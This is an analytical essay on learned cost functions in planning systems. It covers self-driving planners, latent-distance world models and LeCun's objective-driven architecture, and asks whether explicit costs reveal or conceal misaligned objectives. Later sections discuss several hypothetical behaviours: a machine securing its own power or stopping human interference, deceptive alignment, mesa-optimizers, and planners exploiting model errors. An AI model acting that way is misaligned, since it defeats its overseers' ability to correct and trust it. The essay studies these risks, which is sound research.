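| Passing a red light | 10 | 10 (fixed) |
| Coming too close to others | 10 | 10 (fixed) |

The car collided or left its route in 5 of 100 replayed scenes with the learned weights and in 13 with the hand-tuned ones. Huang and colleagues find the learned weights reasonable from a human driver's viewpoint, with route-following as the most important factor. But they warn that the terms have different scales, so the weights may not reflect what drivers care about and do not suit other planners.

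Heading has the largest learned weight, partly because it is measured in radians, a large unit. If the engineers measured heading in degrees, the same cost would need a weight of 0.056, almost equal to the weight on speed, and the car would drive exactly as before. The planner also squares each weight together with its term, so an error $c$ with weight $\omega$ adds $\tfrac12(\omega c)^2$ to the cost. Being one metre from the lane centre therefore adds $\tfrac12(0.31\times1)^2=0.048$, and a heading error of 0.1 radians, about six degrees, adds $\tfrac12(3.23\times0.1)^2=0.052$. These amounts are about equal, although the weight on heading is about ten times the weight on distance from the lane centre.

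Comparing the columns can also mislead. The heading weight fell from 5 to 3.23 during training, but the weights on speed, acceleration and lane position fell by slightly larger proportions, so alignment with the lane became slightly more important relative to those three. The main effect was to make all four less important relative to the two terms whose weights the researchers had fixed.

Much of the driving also depends on parts outside the table. DIPP's solver starts from a plan supplied by a neural network, and when Huang and colleagues replaced that plan with one of constant speed and no steering, failures rose to 17%. In one scene, the car slowed because the system predicted that a cyclist might move in front of it, but the cyclist didn't. Someone who knew all nine weights could not have foreseen the slowdown without also seeing the prediction.

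### When one term can stand in for another

Even with consistent units, training may be unable to separate two terms that rise and fall together. Take a car that brakes from 10 metres per second to a stop. If its brakes take half a second to reach a deceleration of $a$, the jerk is $2a$. Suppose the cost penalises the squares of both, with weights $w_a$ and $w_j$, and charges 8 for each second of braking. Ignoring the short build-up, braking lasts $10/a$ seconds, so the total is

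$$w_a a^2+w_j(2a)^2+8\cdot\frac{10}{a}=(w_a+4w_j)\,a^2+\frac{80}{a}.$$

The plan depends only on $w_a+4w_j$. Whenever that sum is 5, the planner chooses a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The last column shows the plan with gentler brakes, which take a full second to build up, so the jerk is only $a$.

| Weight on acceleration | Weight on jerk | Deceleration with the original brakes | Deceleration with the gentler brakes |
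|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 2.0 | 2.7 |

The first row seems to show that passengers don't mind jerk at all, and the last row seems to show that they mind it as much as acceleration. Both look sensible, and no amount of driving with the original brakes would support one over the other. DIPP's cost also contains terms for acceleration and jerk.

A weight may also mean little if its term was rarely active in training. DIPP's safety term is zero unless another road user comes too close, so data from empty roads would provide no information about its weight. *Deep Fictitious Play-Based Potential Differential Games for Learning Human-Like Interaction* (2025), a model of drivers at junctions without signals, presents its learned weights as interpretable insights into human driving. All of its global weights started at 1 and ended close to 1. The paper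 attributes this to the terms having similar scales from the start, which made 1 nearly optimal. But the weights would also have stayed near 1 if the data hardly constrained them. Retraining from different starting values could distinguish the two explanations.

Constraints can also hide a weight's effect. A lorry with a limiter set to 90 kilometres per hour may drive at 90 whether the reward for speed is moderate or enormous. Before comparing costs, Sadat and colleagues' planner discards trajectories that exceed the car's physical limits, so some of its apparent restraint may come from that filter.

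### Weights and maps produced by a network

In Huang, Karkus and colleagues' *DTPP* (2023), a network sets ten cost weights for each scene. Four apply to speed, jerk and two kinds of acceleration, and one to closeness to other road users. The other five apply to features that nobody can name, which a second network computes from the positions, headings and speeds of nearby road users. Removing these five features lowered the driving score from 0.90 to 0.79, a larger drop than from removing the collision term (0.85) or keeping the weights the same for every scene (0.86).

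DTPP's cost has no term for staying in lane, because DTPP only proposes trajectories that follow a lane. Someone who read only the cost's ten terms might expect the car to wander out of its lane. Huang and colleagues do not claim that people can interpret this cost.

*End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2021) does make that claim, for a cost with no weights to inspect. Its network assigns a cost to every 20-centimetre square in an area of about 140 by 80 metres, at seven moments over three seconds. That produces nearly two million values, and the planner adds up those that lie along each candidate trajectory. Nobody can say what the correct cost of a patch of road is, so training only requires the human driver's trajectory to have a lower total cost than sampled alternatives. The required gap is larger for alternatives that are farther from the human's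 path or break a traffic rule. Within three seconds, 0.78% of the resulting plans led to a collision, compared with 2.21% for a hand-made cost map.

As evidence of interpretability, Zeng and colleagues offer pictures of the cost map and show that the network detects other vehicles and forecasts their motion accurately. But the network outputs the detections and the cost map separately. In one of their experiments, a version trained without the penalty for breaking traffic rules detected vehicles exactly as well as the version trained with it, yet its collision rate was 1.40%. Readers can therefore infer little about the costs from accurate detections. *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) addressed this problem by building the cost directly from the network's predictions of which space other road users will occupy.

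Cost maps have stayed popular. *Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learned one from cameras alone and called it interpretable. *PLAN-S* (2026) found that a hand-designed map did better than a learned one in easy and medium scenes but worse in hard ones. So the learned map helps most where a person would also find the car's behaviour hardest to predict.

Abouelazm and colleagues came closer to measuring readability. They measured how often a random unsafe trajectory has a higher cost than a random safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. On the dataset used for training, their planner scored 0.86, and one trained with a loss like that of Zeng and colleagues scored 0.70. On new recordings from Germany, the scores fell to 0.63 and 0.59. Abouelazm and colleagues conclude that their safety ordering generalises, and their planner did have the lowest collision rate there. But at 0.63,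 a person who used the cost to pick the safe trajectory from a random pair of one safe and one unsafe would be wrong more than a third of the time.

The planner also never evaluates the trajectory it chooses. It blends similar low-cost candidates into one trajectory and gives it an average of their costs. Engineers can still understand and rely on one part of the cost without understanding the rest. Costs run from 0 to 100, and an outside signal, such as a message from a traffic light that it is red, can raise the cost to 100 for any trajectory that would break a rule.

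### Finding the term that pulls

A learned cost may be easier to read when the question is about one plan. In *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections*, Barron and Zhang (2025) start from a complaint such as "the robot should move faster here" and work out which cost terms pull the plan in that direction and which pull against it.

A planner settles where the slopes of its cost terms balance, whatever the sizes of the terms, so engineers can be wrong when they blame the term with the highest cost, as they often do. Suppose a robot drives 1 metre per second too slowly and is 1 centimetre inside the safety buffer around an obstacle, and each extra metre per second would take it a metre further in. With Barron and Zhang's weights of 10 on speed and 1,000 on obstacles, the speed term costs $\tfrac12\cdot10\cdot1^2=5$ and the obstacle term only $\tfrac12\cdot1000\cdot0.01^2=0.05$.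 But both slopes with respect to speed have a magnitude of 10, so the two terms push the speed equally hard in opposite directions.

Their consistency score for a term $\ell$ with weight $w$ is

$$\big\langle a,\;-w\,F\,\nabla\ell\,\big\rangle,$$

where $a$ is the requested direction of change, $\nabla\ell$ is the term's slope with respect to the planned actions, and $F$ converts a change in actions into a change in the whole plan. A positive score means that the term on its own would move the plan as requested.

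In the first experiment, a simulated robot planning five seconds ahead slowed down for an obstacle that its sensors had wrongly reported. Barron and Zhang requested more speed one second into the plan. The obstacle term was zero at that moment and became active almost four seconds later. Even over the whole plan, the speed term was about ten times larger than the obstacle term. The scores still identified the obstacle term, and when they removed it, the robot sped up.

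In the second experiment, the robot followed a vehicle that moved at a steady speed, but for ten rounds of planning it wrongly predicted that the vehicle would brake. The headway term never exceeded 0.001 in those rounds, yet the scores correctly identified it as the term responsible for the slowdown. Barron and Zhang note that the result would have been similar if the vehicle had really braked, so a person must still discover that the prediction was wrong.

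They also used corrections to tune weights, and the resulting weights are easy to misread. When predictions were accurate for one second and wrong afterwards, the weight on headway became small after the first second. The small weight compensates for bad predictions and does not mean that the designers stop caring about headway. In a scene with no obstacles or other vehicles, they set the obstacle and headway weights to zero, so a robot that reused those weights in traffic would ignore both.

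The scores describe only small changes around one plan. For linear systems, Barron and Zhang prove that raising the weight of a helpful term gives some plan in the requested direction a lower cost than the old plan. They do not prove that the new best plan lies in that direction, though they report that it does in practice. They also report using the method on a lot of real-world data, but the published experiments are simulations and do not test whether the scores help people predict behaviour.

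### When the cost is a distance between vectors

Some robots plan with a cost that has no named terms. In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), an encoder network turns a camera image into a long list of numbers, called a latent state, and another model predicts how a robot's actions will change it. The cost of a plan is the distance between the predicted final state and the latent state of a goal picture, measured as the sum of the absolute differences between their numbers. The robot replans after every action, as in MPC. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), the system was trained on over a million hours of internet video but less than 62 hours of robot video, and could then plan for real robot arms without a task-specific reward.

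Whether a person can predict behaviour from a cost like "get close to the goal picture" depends on which situations the encoder places close together. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) examines this in LeWM, a newer model that also plans by latent distance. In the simplest task, a dot must travel between two rooms through a doorway. The researchers computed the cost with the dot at each point of a grid. Within 12 pixels of the goal, the cost ranked positions almost correctly; its rank correlation with the true path length was 0.91. Over both rooms, the correlation was −0.17. Some distant regions had misleadingly low costs, and the dot got stuck in them. It reached 91% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 27% of those 75 steps away.

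You and colleagues then replaced only the cost. The new cost measures the shortest route through a network of neighbouring latent states from the training data, and it raised success at 75 steps to about 95%. It also outperformed the old cost when a perfect simulator replaced the prediction model, so the improvement did not come only from compensating for prediction errors. In two harder tasks, moving a cube and pushing a block, success on the most distant goals rose by about 15 percentage points.

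V-JEPA 2's planner relies on the same assumption, although these results do not establish that it has the same fault. The problem also occurs with text. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) compared 21,003 pairs of states and goals and found that distances between pre-trained embeddings did not reflect the number of actions needed to reach the goal.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, found the same failure in a reproduction of LeWM. Beyond a certain distance from the goal, moving farther away lowered the cost, although a linear formula could recover the dot's position almost exactly from the latent states. Singh trained a replacement cost to estimate how many frames of video separate two states, and the dot then reached 49 of 50 distant goals instead of 13. For pairs of positions equally far apart, the new cost was 24% higher if the wall lay between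 them, whereas the original cost was 4% lower.

A cost measured in frames also has a plain meaning, the time needed to reach the goal. But that meaning may hold only for real images, and a planner scores predicted states. On the weights LeWM's developers released, the estimates were off by about 10 frames for real images and 18 for predicted states. Training on predicted states as well reduced the error on them to 8 frames. Yet on the same released weights, the dot reached only 17 of 50 distant goals, compared with 35 when the cost was the distance between positions recovered by the linear formula.

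## Does explicit planning expose or conceal a misaligned objective?

Singh's cost had a plain meaning, yet with one version of the model the dot still missed most of its distant goals. So people can understand a cost and still be wrong about what the planner will bring about. Many engineers nevertheless expect a misaligned objective, one that leads a system to outcomes its designers rank as worse, to be easier to find in a written cost than in the weights of a neural network. That expectation rests on four premises:

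1. The planner acts on the written cost.
2. People can inspect that cost.
3. A wrong goal would show up in it.
4. Editing it would correct the behaviour.

All four hold for a planner with a hand-written cost, an accurate model and a good solver. Training can undermine any of them, most easily the third.

### The case for explicit structure

The best-known advocate of explicit planning is Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, a company he founded. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposed a machine that plans by model predictive control, using a learned prediction model that he calls a world model. Its cost has two parts:

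$$C(s)=\sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s)+\sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s).$$

The first sum is the intrinsic cost, which engineers build in. In a robot, it might rise when the robot overheats, its battery runs low or people nearby are in pain. The second is the critic, which learns to predict later values of the intrinsic cost. Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ to suit the task. LeCun requires that training never change the intrinsic cost, to prevent "an uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". He also argues that an objective is simpler to design than a complete behaviour, and more robust, because the machine can find new actions when conditions change.

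In a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (LeCun, 2024), LeCun presented such systems as "steerable and safe". He sketched the approach again in talks in 2025. *AMI not AGI?*, a Language Log post, points to V-JEPA 2 as a more technical example of it. In an October 2026 interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he blamed recent break-outs by AI agents on poor oversight and badly designed test environments, and called them "totally preventable". Those agents came from other companies and did not use his design, so the incidents don't test it. But the remark fits his general view that engineers can find and fix such faults.

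*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses explicit structure for a different reason. It proposes a mathematical world model, a specification of which effects on the world are acceptable, and a verifier that proves that, under the model, an AI system meets the specification. Such a proof requires stating the goal and the model separately.

Many researchers worry about the alternative, a network that plans internally. In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues called such a network a mesa-optimizer. Training produces a system that itself searches for good actions, judged by an objective that nobody wrote. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, nothing guarantees that this inner objective matches the training loss, since the two have to agree only on the training data.

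An explicit planner removes part of this problem, because engineers know where the search takes place and which function it minimises. But a tuned cost $J_\theta$ only had to produce good behaviour in training, so it can still differ from the designer's cost, just as an inner objective can differ from the training loss.

### The planner acts on predicted cost

A planner minimises its cost over the futures its model predicts, so hard optimisation can produce plans that rely on the model's errors. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *CriticJEPA* on a simulated robot navigating a maze. They kept the learned model fixed and optimised each plan by gradient descent for 0, 10, 30 or 90 steps. At 720 points along the robot's runs, they carried out the plans and measured how far the result was from the current subgoal.

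The real error fell from 25.3 to 23.0 during the first ten steps, but was 22.8 after 30 steps and 23.4 after 90. The predicted error kept falling all the while, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. Liu and colleagues explain this by writing the predicted cost of a plan $a$ as

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a)=C_{\text{true}}(a)-\epsilon(a),$$

where $\epsilon$ is the model's optimism. A step can lower the predicted cost by lowering the true cost or by raising the optimism, and the planner cannot distinguish the two. Once the real improvements are used up, further steps mostly find plans about which the model is wrong.

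The same model could still judge ordinary plans better than chance, picking the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, against 12.5% for a random choice. When the eight plans came from the long gradient search, its accuracy fell to 12%, about chance. Liu and colleagues therefore trained a network on recorded movements to propose plans, and used the predicted cost only to choose among them. With 100 proposals and no gradient steps, the real error was 20.2, lower than gradient search achieved at any length.

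This remedy improves control but gives the cost less influence over which plan is chosen. The planner cannot choose a plan that the network never proposes, however low its cost would be. Similarly, DTPP's car stayed in its lane because of the plans that were proposed, since its cost had no penalty for leaving the lane.

*When More Planning Hurts* (Chen, 2026) reports a smaller example from a task in which a simulated robot pushes a block. In one scene, extra planning at a single decision lowered the predicted cost of the chosen plan from 19.7 to 10.3, but the robot then failed a task it had completed with less planning. Every change in outcome came from that scene, one of eight, and Chen could not determine the cause, so the study provides little evidence about how often this happens.

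Neither result means that the cost contained a wrong goal. The results also show an advantage of explicit planners. Liu and colleagues could find the gap because the planner had computed a predicted error that they could compare with the real one. A neural policy that outputs only an action does not provide a predicted error.

LeCun's design contains a larger exception to the first premise. Planning takes a lot of computation, so he also describes a fast mode in which a policy network goes directly from perception to action, without using the cost or the world model. The machine trains this network to copy its own planner. If engineers later edited the cost, the network would keep following the old cost until they retrained it.

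### A goal carried by the model

Suppose the designers of the steering vehicle fix the cost at $s^2+2a^2$, as before, and allow training to change only the prediction model. The vehicle actually moves from $s$ to $s+a$. The outer loss trains the planner to imitate a recorded driver who removes a fifth of the error at each step, $a=-0.2s$, whereas the optimal action under the designers' cost is $a=-0.5s$.

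Let the model be $ms+a$, with $m$ free to change. Over an unlimited horizon, the planner expects a lowest total of $Ps^2$ and chooses its action accordingly:

$$P=1+\frac{2m^2P}{2+P},\qquad a=-\frac{mP}{2+P}\,s .$$

With the correct value, $m=1$, this gives $P=2$ and $a=-0.5s$. Training lowers $m$ until the planner matches the driver, which happens at $m=0.53$, where $P=1.21$ and $a=-0.2s$. In this model the road is shaped like a gutter and carries the vehicle almost halfway back to the centre by itself, so there is little need to steer. The real road is flat, and the real total is

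$$\frac{1+2\times0.2^2}{1-0.8^2}\,s^2=3.00\,s^2$$

instead of $2.00s^2$.

The imitation loss is now zero and the cost is exactly what the designers wrote, but the vehicle drives as if it had an accurate model and the cost $0.1s^2+2a^2$. This is also the only cost without a product term that explains the behaviour of the driver, who cares a tenth as much as the designers about being in the centre. Training has put the driver's preference into the model, so reading the cost will not reveal it.

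One could object that the vehicle's objective is right and its model is wrong. On this road, a wrong objective would produce the same driving, so the distinction matters only when something changes. If engineers install a correct model, the vehicle steers by $-0.5s$ again, which it would not do if the driver's preference were in the cost.

A better defence of explicit planning is that the model's error is easy to catch. When the vehicle starts one metre off-centre, the planner predicts that it will be 33 centimetres off-centre after one step, but it will be 80. The planner also predicts a total cost of $1.21s^2$ and incurs $3.00s^2$. An engineer who compares predictions with observations will notice at once, whereas one who judges the model by how well the vehicle imitates the driver will think it perfect. This is a strong argument for what Reiter and colleagues call aligned learning, in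 which the model has to fit observed motion.

It also shows where the kind of proof Dalrymple and colleagues want would need support. A verifier could correctly prove that this planner minimises $s^2+2a^2$ under the model $0.53s+a$, but the vehicle would still drive as the relaxed driver does.

### Other places for the same preference

Parts of the planner other than the model can also conceal a misaligned objective. Each change in the table makes a vehicle one metre off-centre steer back 0.2 metres instead of 0.5, while the other parts stay as the designers intended. The horizon is unlimited except in the terminal cost row, where the planner plans only one step ahead.

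| What training changes | Intended | After training | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage cost | $s^2+2a^2$ | $0.1s^2+2a^2$ | Reading the stage cost |
| Prediction model | $s+a$ | $0.53s+a$ | Comparing predicted and real positions |
| Terminal cost | $2s^2$ | $0.5s^2$ | Lengthening the horizon |
| Perception | Reports $s$ | Reports $0.4s$ | Measuring the distance independently |
| Limit on steering per step | None needed | 0.2 metres | Checking which limits the plan reaches |

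The wrong terminal cost loses influence as the horizon grows. The planner corrects 41% of the error with two steps and 48% with three. A limit, by contrast, applies at any horizon. It acts like an infinite penalty on everything beyond it, so a learned rule that forbids the left lane amounts to a preference about lanes even if the cost has no term for them. Training tightened the limits in one of Gros and Zanon's planners, though the tighter limits served to keep the system out of a heavily penalised region.

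Someone who read only the stage cost would miss four of the five changes, so the third premise is false as stated. A weaker version still holds. In a planner with separate parts, a wrong goal has to be in one of them, and engineers can check whether each part does its job. This isn't true of an ordinary neural policy. But finding the wrong goal this way requires checking every part that training could have changed, and it assumes that the parts have a meaning outside the system.

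Perception can break that assumption. If the perception system reports $z=0.316s$ and engineers fit the model to these reports, the correct model is $z+0.316a$, and it predicts every later report correctly. The planner minimises $z^2+2a^2$, which looks like the designers' cost but equals $0.1s^2+2a^2$ in metres, so the vehicle again steers by $-0.2s$. Comparing predictions with later reports finds no error, so someone has to measure the vehicle's real distance from the centre to detect the problem.

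### A fixed cost with learned inputs

Systems that plan in latent states generally face this problem, because their states have no units that a person could check against a physical measurement. LeCun's intrinsic cost is fixed, but its inputs come from perception and the world model, which both learn. He adds that gradients of the cost can flow back through both for learning. If engineers used those gradients to reduce the cost itself, training could change perception so that the cost registers less pain, even though the machine avoids none.

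*LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2023) is the fullest criticism of the design. In reply to a reader, Byrnes asks how an unchangeable cost is supposed to work if its input latent variables keep changing. Engineers can stop these changes by freezing perception, as Liu and colleagues did, but this also preserves any faults perception had when it was frozen.

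However, Byrnes mainly criticises the intrinsic cost, which LeCun protects from training. LeCun suggests including hunger, pain and curiosity in it. If the hunger term penalises a low battery, a very capable machine that predicts people might not recharge it has a reason to secure its own power supply without asking. It has similar reasons to prevent people from causing it pain or withholding new experiences. Byrnes expects many other goals to have the same effect, so removing those three terms would not be enough.

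LeCun also suggests terms for empathy, such as low cost when nearby people are joyful, but does not explain how to compute them. Byrnes guesses that engineers would have people label video frames for joy, praise and pain, train a network to predict the labels, and freeze that network inside the cost. Such a network might give an excellent score to a scene of people strapped to beds on a heroin drip who keep thanking the machine. The cost would then be wrong even though it is fixed, easy to describe and actually used by the planner.

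The trained critic adds a second problem, because it has to forecast the cost of plans unlike any the machine has tried, just as the frozen network has to score situations unlike any that people labelled. The planner looks for low scores, so it tends to find situations that the network or the critic scores wrongly. The maze robot is a mild example. Longer search made its model's predictions more optimistic, but this mostly wasted computation, and the real error was only slightly above its lowest value. Byrnes has in mind machines that could invent new technology. Their plans could depart much further from past experience, and maze experiments can't establish what would happen then.

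The critic may also have to capture much of what people care about. *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models* (2023), which LeCun co-wrote, uses changes in the critic to represent the influence of culture, norms and other people. LeCun also lists inverse reinforcement learning as a way to produce part of the critic from expert demonstrations. That part would be a tuned cost like any other, and many versions of it would fit the same demonstrations.

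Byrnes still sees value in explicit structure. Even if the world model and the critic are each a mass of unreadable numbers, he writes, it matters that there are two of them, and that engineers know where each is stored, what it does and how training updates it. A reader objected that values can easily leak into the world model, so researchers should ignore the labels and study the architecture and the training. The $0.53s+a$ model is an example of such a leak. An engineer can catch it by checking the model separately, but only because the label correctly identifies where the predictions are. Byrnes and the reader are therefore both partly right, since engineers can use the labels to decide where to look, but what they are likely to find there depends on the training method.

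As a repair, another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the world model's states into text, and letting that model change only slowly so that people can keep up. *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a post that grew out of the same discussion, suggests changes to the architecture. Byrnes thinks that good enough tools for interpreting the critic could make up for an imperfect intrinsic cost, because people could compare the machine's motives directly with what they intended.

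### Changing the goal by editing the cost

John Wentworth argues for the fourth premise in his post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*. He proposes finding the search process inside a trained network and pointing it at a better target. Much of the difficulty lies in finding the search and where it stores its target, and in an explicit planner both are in the code.

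There is good evidence that replacing only a planner's cost sometimes works. When You et al. did this in LeWM, the dot reached nearly all of its most distant goals. But LeWM's model had learned to predict what would happen next without reference to any particular goal, while other planners contain parts that are useful only for the old goal.

In the steering example, the obvious response to slow corrections is to raise the weight on $s^2$. With the $0.53s+a$ model, that weight would have to rise from 1 to about 33 before the vehicle steered by $-0.5s$. No weight could make it correct more than 53% of the error, because the model predicts that the road will remove the rest. Raising the weight helps, but an engineer would need to know about the model to choose how far to raise it, and an engineer who knew that would do better to correct the model.

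With a learned terminal cost, changing the stage cost can have almost no effect on behaviour. Suppose the model is right and the terminal cost is $2s^2$, which is exact for the original goal. The designers now want the vehicle to drive half a metre to the right, so they change the stage cost to $(s-0.5)^2+2a^2$. A planner that looks one step ahead still returns the vehicle to the centre, because the new term applies only to the present position, which no action can alter. With two steps, the vehicle settles 25 centimetres to the right, and with three steps, 37.5 centimetres. It reaches the new target only if the horizon is very long or the engineers also replace the terminal cost.

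Chess programs have the same difficulty on a larger scale. Stockfish combines search with specialised methods for judging whether a position is likely to win. If an engineer changed its goal to keeping as many pawns as possible, the search would still run, but those judgments would no longer guide it well and its tables of solved endgames would be useless. The more a planner's skill depends on such learned aids, the less an edit to the written cost achieves. Engineers can retrain the aids for the new goal, so the fourth premise is true of many planners, but only after retraining.

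### Planning inside a network

The best evidence on how much worse off people are without a written cost comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around walls and onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless move can make a level unsolvable. Researchers have closely studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns the game by reinforcement learning without a written planner, model or cost.

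Bush, Chung and colleagues showed in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that such a network plans. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether the player would later step onto each square, and from which side. Other probes predicted where the player would push each box. The predictions for the whole board form a plan, which becomes more accurate if the network has extra time before its first move.

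To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the long route. The player took the long route and solved the level in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on the layer altered. When the route was one for pushing a box, the change worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Changes of similar size based on untrained probes worked in only 4% to 34%. Researchers can therefore find plans that nobody wrote and use them to steer the network, but these plans show what the network is about to do, not what it would count as success.

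*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) came closer to identifying an objective. The Sokoban network it studies has 96 internal maps of the board, called channels, and 59 of them hold planned paths. In these channels, a strong signal on a square means that a box or the player should leave that square in a certain direction. Paths grow a few squares at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into a wall, a negative signal travels back along the path and erases it. Where two paths compete, the stronger signal suppresses the weaker one.

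These signals work rather like values. In training, each move lost the network 0.1 points, so a longer path should have a lower value, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that the signals do not reflect length at all. The network tends to take short paths because they connect box and target sooner and then suppress competing paths. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two paths.

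The network's preference about path length is in the way it searches, so someone who read its value-like signals as a cost would wrongly conclude that it had no such preference. Similarly, the vehicle's lack of preference for the lane centre was in the model. A preference can therefore be outside the apparent objective whether or not engineers wrote the planner.

An explicit planner can print its plan, so finding it takes far less work than in the Sokoban network. It took several studies to find that network's plan and partly explain how it forms, and 21 of the 96 channels still have no clear interpretation. The game made this easier because the network's channels have the same layout as the board. Researchers are trying similar methods on language models. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a decoder that tries to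 recover a ten-move plan from a model's activity before and after it reasons. The decoder learns from the moves the model went on to make, so it too looks for plans.

In interpretability research, Bush and colleagues accepted their labels for a network's activity only after they changed the activity and saw the behaviour change as the labels implied. Readers of a cost could test the name of a term, such as "comfort", in the same way by changing the term's weight. These names have not been tested like this, even though changing a weight takes far less effort than changing a network's activity.

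Deceptive alignment is one danger that does grow with the size of the learned parts. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes it as a case where a model that understands it is being trained behaves well so that training will not change its objective. A cost with nine weights cannot do this. A very large world model could in principle contain a second planner with its own aims, but Byrnes considers that unlikely in systems of this kind and thinks engineers could guard against it.

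### Compensation or a wrong goal?

Engineers who find that a cost or a model differs from what they intended still have to decide whether the difference matters. It may be a compensation that helps the system do what the designers want, or a misaligned objective that makes the outcome worse by their standard, and the two can look alike when engineers inspect only the cost or model.

The most direct evidence comes from undoing the change and scoring real runs with the designer's cost. When the steering vehicle had the faulty model $1.2s+a$, switching from the tuned cost back to the designer's would have raised the real total, so the tuned cost was compensating for the model's error. Replacing the $0.53s+a$ model with the correct one lowers the total from $3.00s^2$ to $2.00s^2$, so that model was not compensating for anything.

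This requires either a designer's cost to score with or people who can judge the finished runs. The outer loss can't replace them if it is causing the problem. Measured by imitation, the $0.53s+a$ model is perfect and the correct model is worse.

Engineers can also test for the cause by removing the suspected fault and training again. If the learned change was compensating for that fault, it should not reappear. In Gros and Zanon's evaporator example, the parameters hardly changed once the model was right. A preference that comes from the outer loss should return. For example, training the vehicle's model to imitate the relaxed driver will bring it back to $0.53s+a$, however often engineers reset it.

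Even a proven compensation is harmless only while the fault it offsets lasts. If engineers correct the $1.2s+a$ model but keep the cost tuned around it, the vehicle steers by $-0.2s$, exactly as it does with the relaxed driver's preference hidden in its model. Hubinger and colleagues call this suboptimality alignment, where a system behaves well in training because of some limitation and may stop when the limitation is removed. Whether a number is a compensation therefore depends on the rest of the system, and any upgrade can change the answer. The bird that couldn't see its food hunted well with a reward that was mostly for novelty. With a perfect memory and the same reward, it would have good reason to keep seeking novelty and put off eating the worms.

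It therefore makes sense to look for situations where the intended goal and the substitute diverge, and to ask how much the difference matters there. Taufeeque and colleagues call their network's divergence from its reward "benign". In ordinary levels the first path to connect is usually the short one, and when it isn't, each extra move lowers the reward by a tenth of a point. The lowered collision penalty in Jain and colleagues' car is also a compensation, but there the two diverge when the lowest-cost plan passes too close to another car.

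## Testing a tuned cost and tying it to the designer's goal

A compensation like the lowered collision penalty becomes visible only when something else changes. Engineers can make that change in a simulator before an upgrade or an unfamiliar road causes it.

### Replacing one part at a time

In a replacement test, engineers keep the tuned cost fixed, replace the model, horizon or solver with a better one, and score the new runs with the designer's cost. They also need to make the same replacement in a planner that optimizes the designer's cost, because a better part can worsen results for reasons unrelated to tuning. For example, a longer horizon makes a poor model predict further ahead, where its errors are larger.

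| Replacement | If only the planner with the tuned cost does worse | If both planners do worse |
|---|---|---|
| A more accurate model | The tuned cost was correcting for the old model | The old model's errors were offsetting some other fault |
| A longer horizon | The tuned cost was correcting for the short horizon | The model is unreliable that far ahead |
| A more thorough solver | The tuned cost was guiding the old search | The lowest-cost plans exploit the model's errors |

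Each test detects only compensation for the part it replaces. The steering planner with the faulty model $1.2s+a$ behaves perfectly at any horizon, so lengthening its horizon does not expose the problem. Correcting its model does, because the real total rises from $2.00s^2$ to $3.00s^2$. Only a longer horizon exposes the extra penalty for staying in lane, which does harm once the planner looks 15 steps ahead, however good the model is.

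A cost can pass all three tests without measuring outcomes. The copying cost $2(a+0.5s)^2$, for example, gives $a=-0.5s$ with any model, horizon or solver. Engineers can detect this only by changing the vehicle itself and giving the planner a correct model of the change. Suppose the steering becomes four times as strong. With the cost $s^2+2a^2$, the planner steers by about $-0.22s$, which removes nine tenths of the error in one step. With the copying cost, it still steers by $-0.5s$, so the vehicle ends up equally far off on the other side and swings back and forth forever. Unchanged behaviour after a replacement is therefore ambiguous. Better driving is more encouraging, because it shows that the planner can use the better part when it plans with that cost.

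These tests cannot be run on some costs. For example, the largest version of Sadat and colleagues' planner has separate weights for each of 21 time steps, so it has no weights for a 22nd step.

### Training a new agent on an old reward

In a more drastic version of the test, reinforcement learning researchers freeze a learned reward and replace the whole agent. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, did this with rewards learned from comparisons between short pieces of behaviour. A simulated judge with access to the true reward made the comparisons. One agent trained alongside the reward and supplied the behaviour to compare. The researchers then froze the reward, trained a new agent on it from a random start with the same algorithm, and scored both agents on the true reward.

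Their main test used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They varied how long the original agent trained, from 1 million to 8 million steps, and kept the number of comparisons at 2,000. For each setting, they learned ten rewards and trained five new agents on each. When the original agents trained longer, they performed better, but the new agents trained on the resulting rewards performed worse. A team that judged each reward by the original agent's performance would have preferred the rewards that were worst for training new agents.

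McKinney and colleagues suggest that a well-trained agent supplies mostly good behaviour for comparison, so the reward learns to distinguish good running from slightly better running but gets little data on the poor behaviour a new agent starts with. A second experiment supports the general idea that gaps in the data matter. In a grid of two rooms, the original agents mostly stayed in the rewarding room, and the learned reward sometimes had false peaks in the other one. Some new agents headed for these peaks and scored close to zero. When the researchers averaged five separately trained rewards, the false peaks shrank and every new agent did at least as well as the original, whose performance hardly changed.

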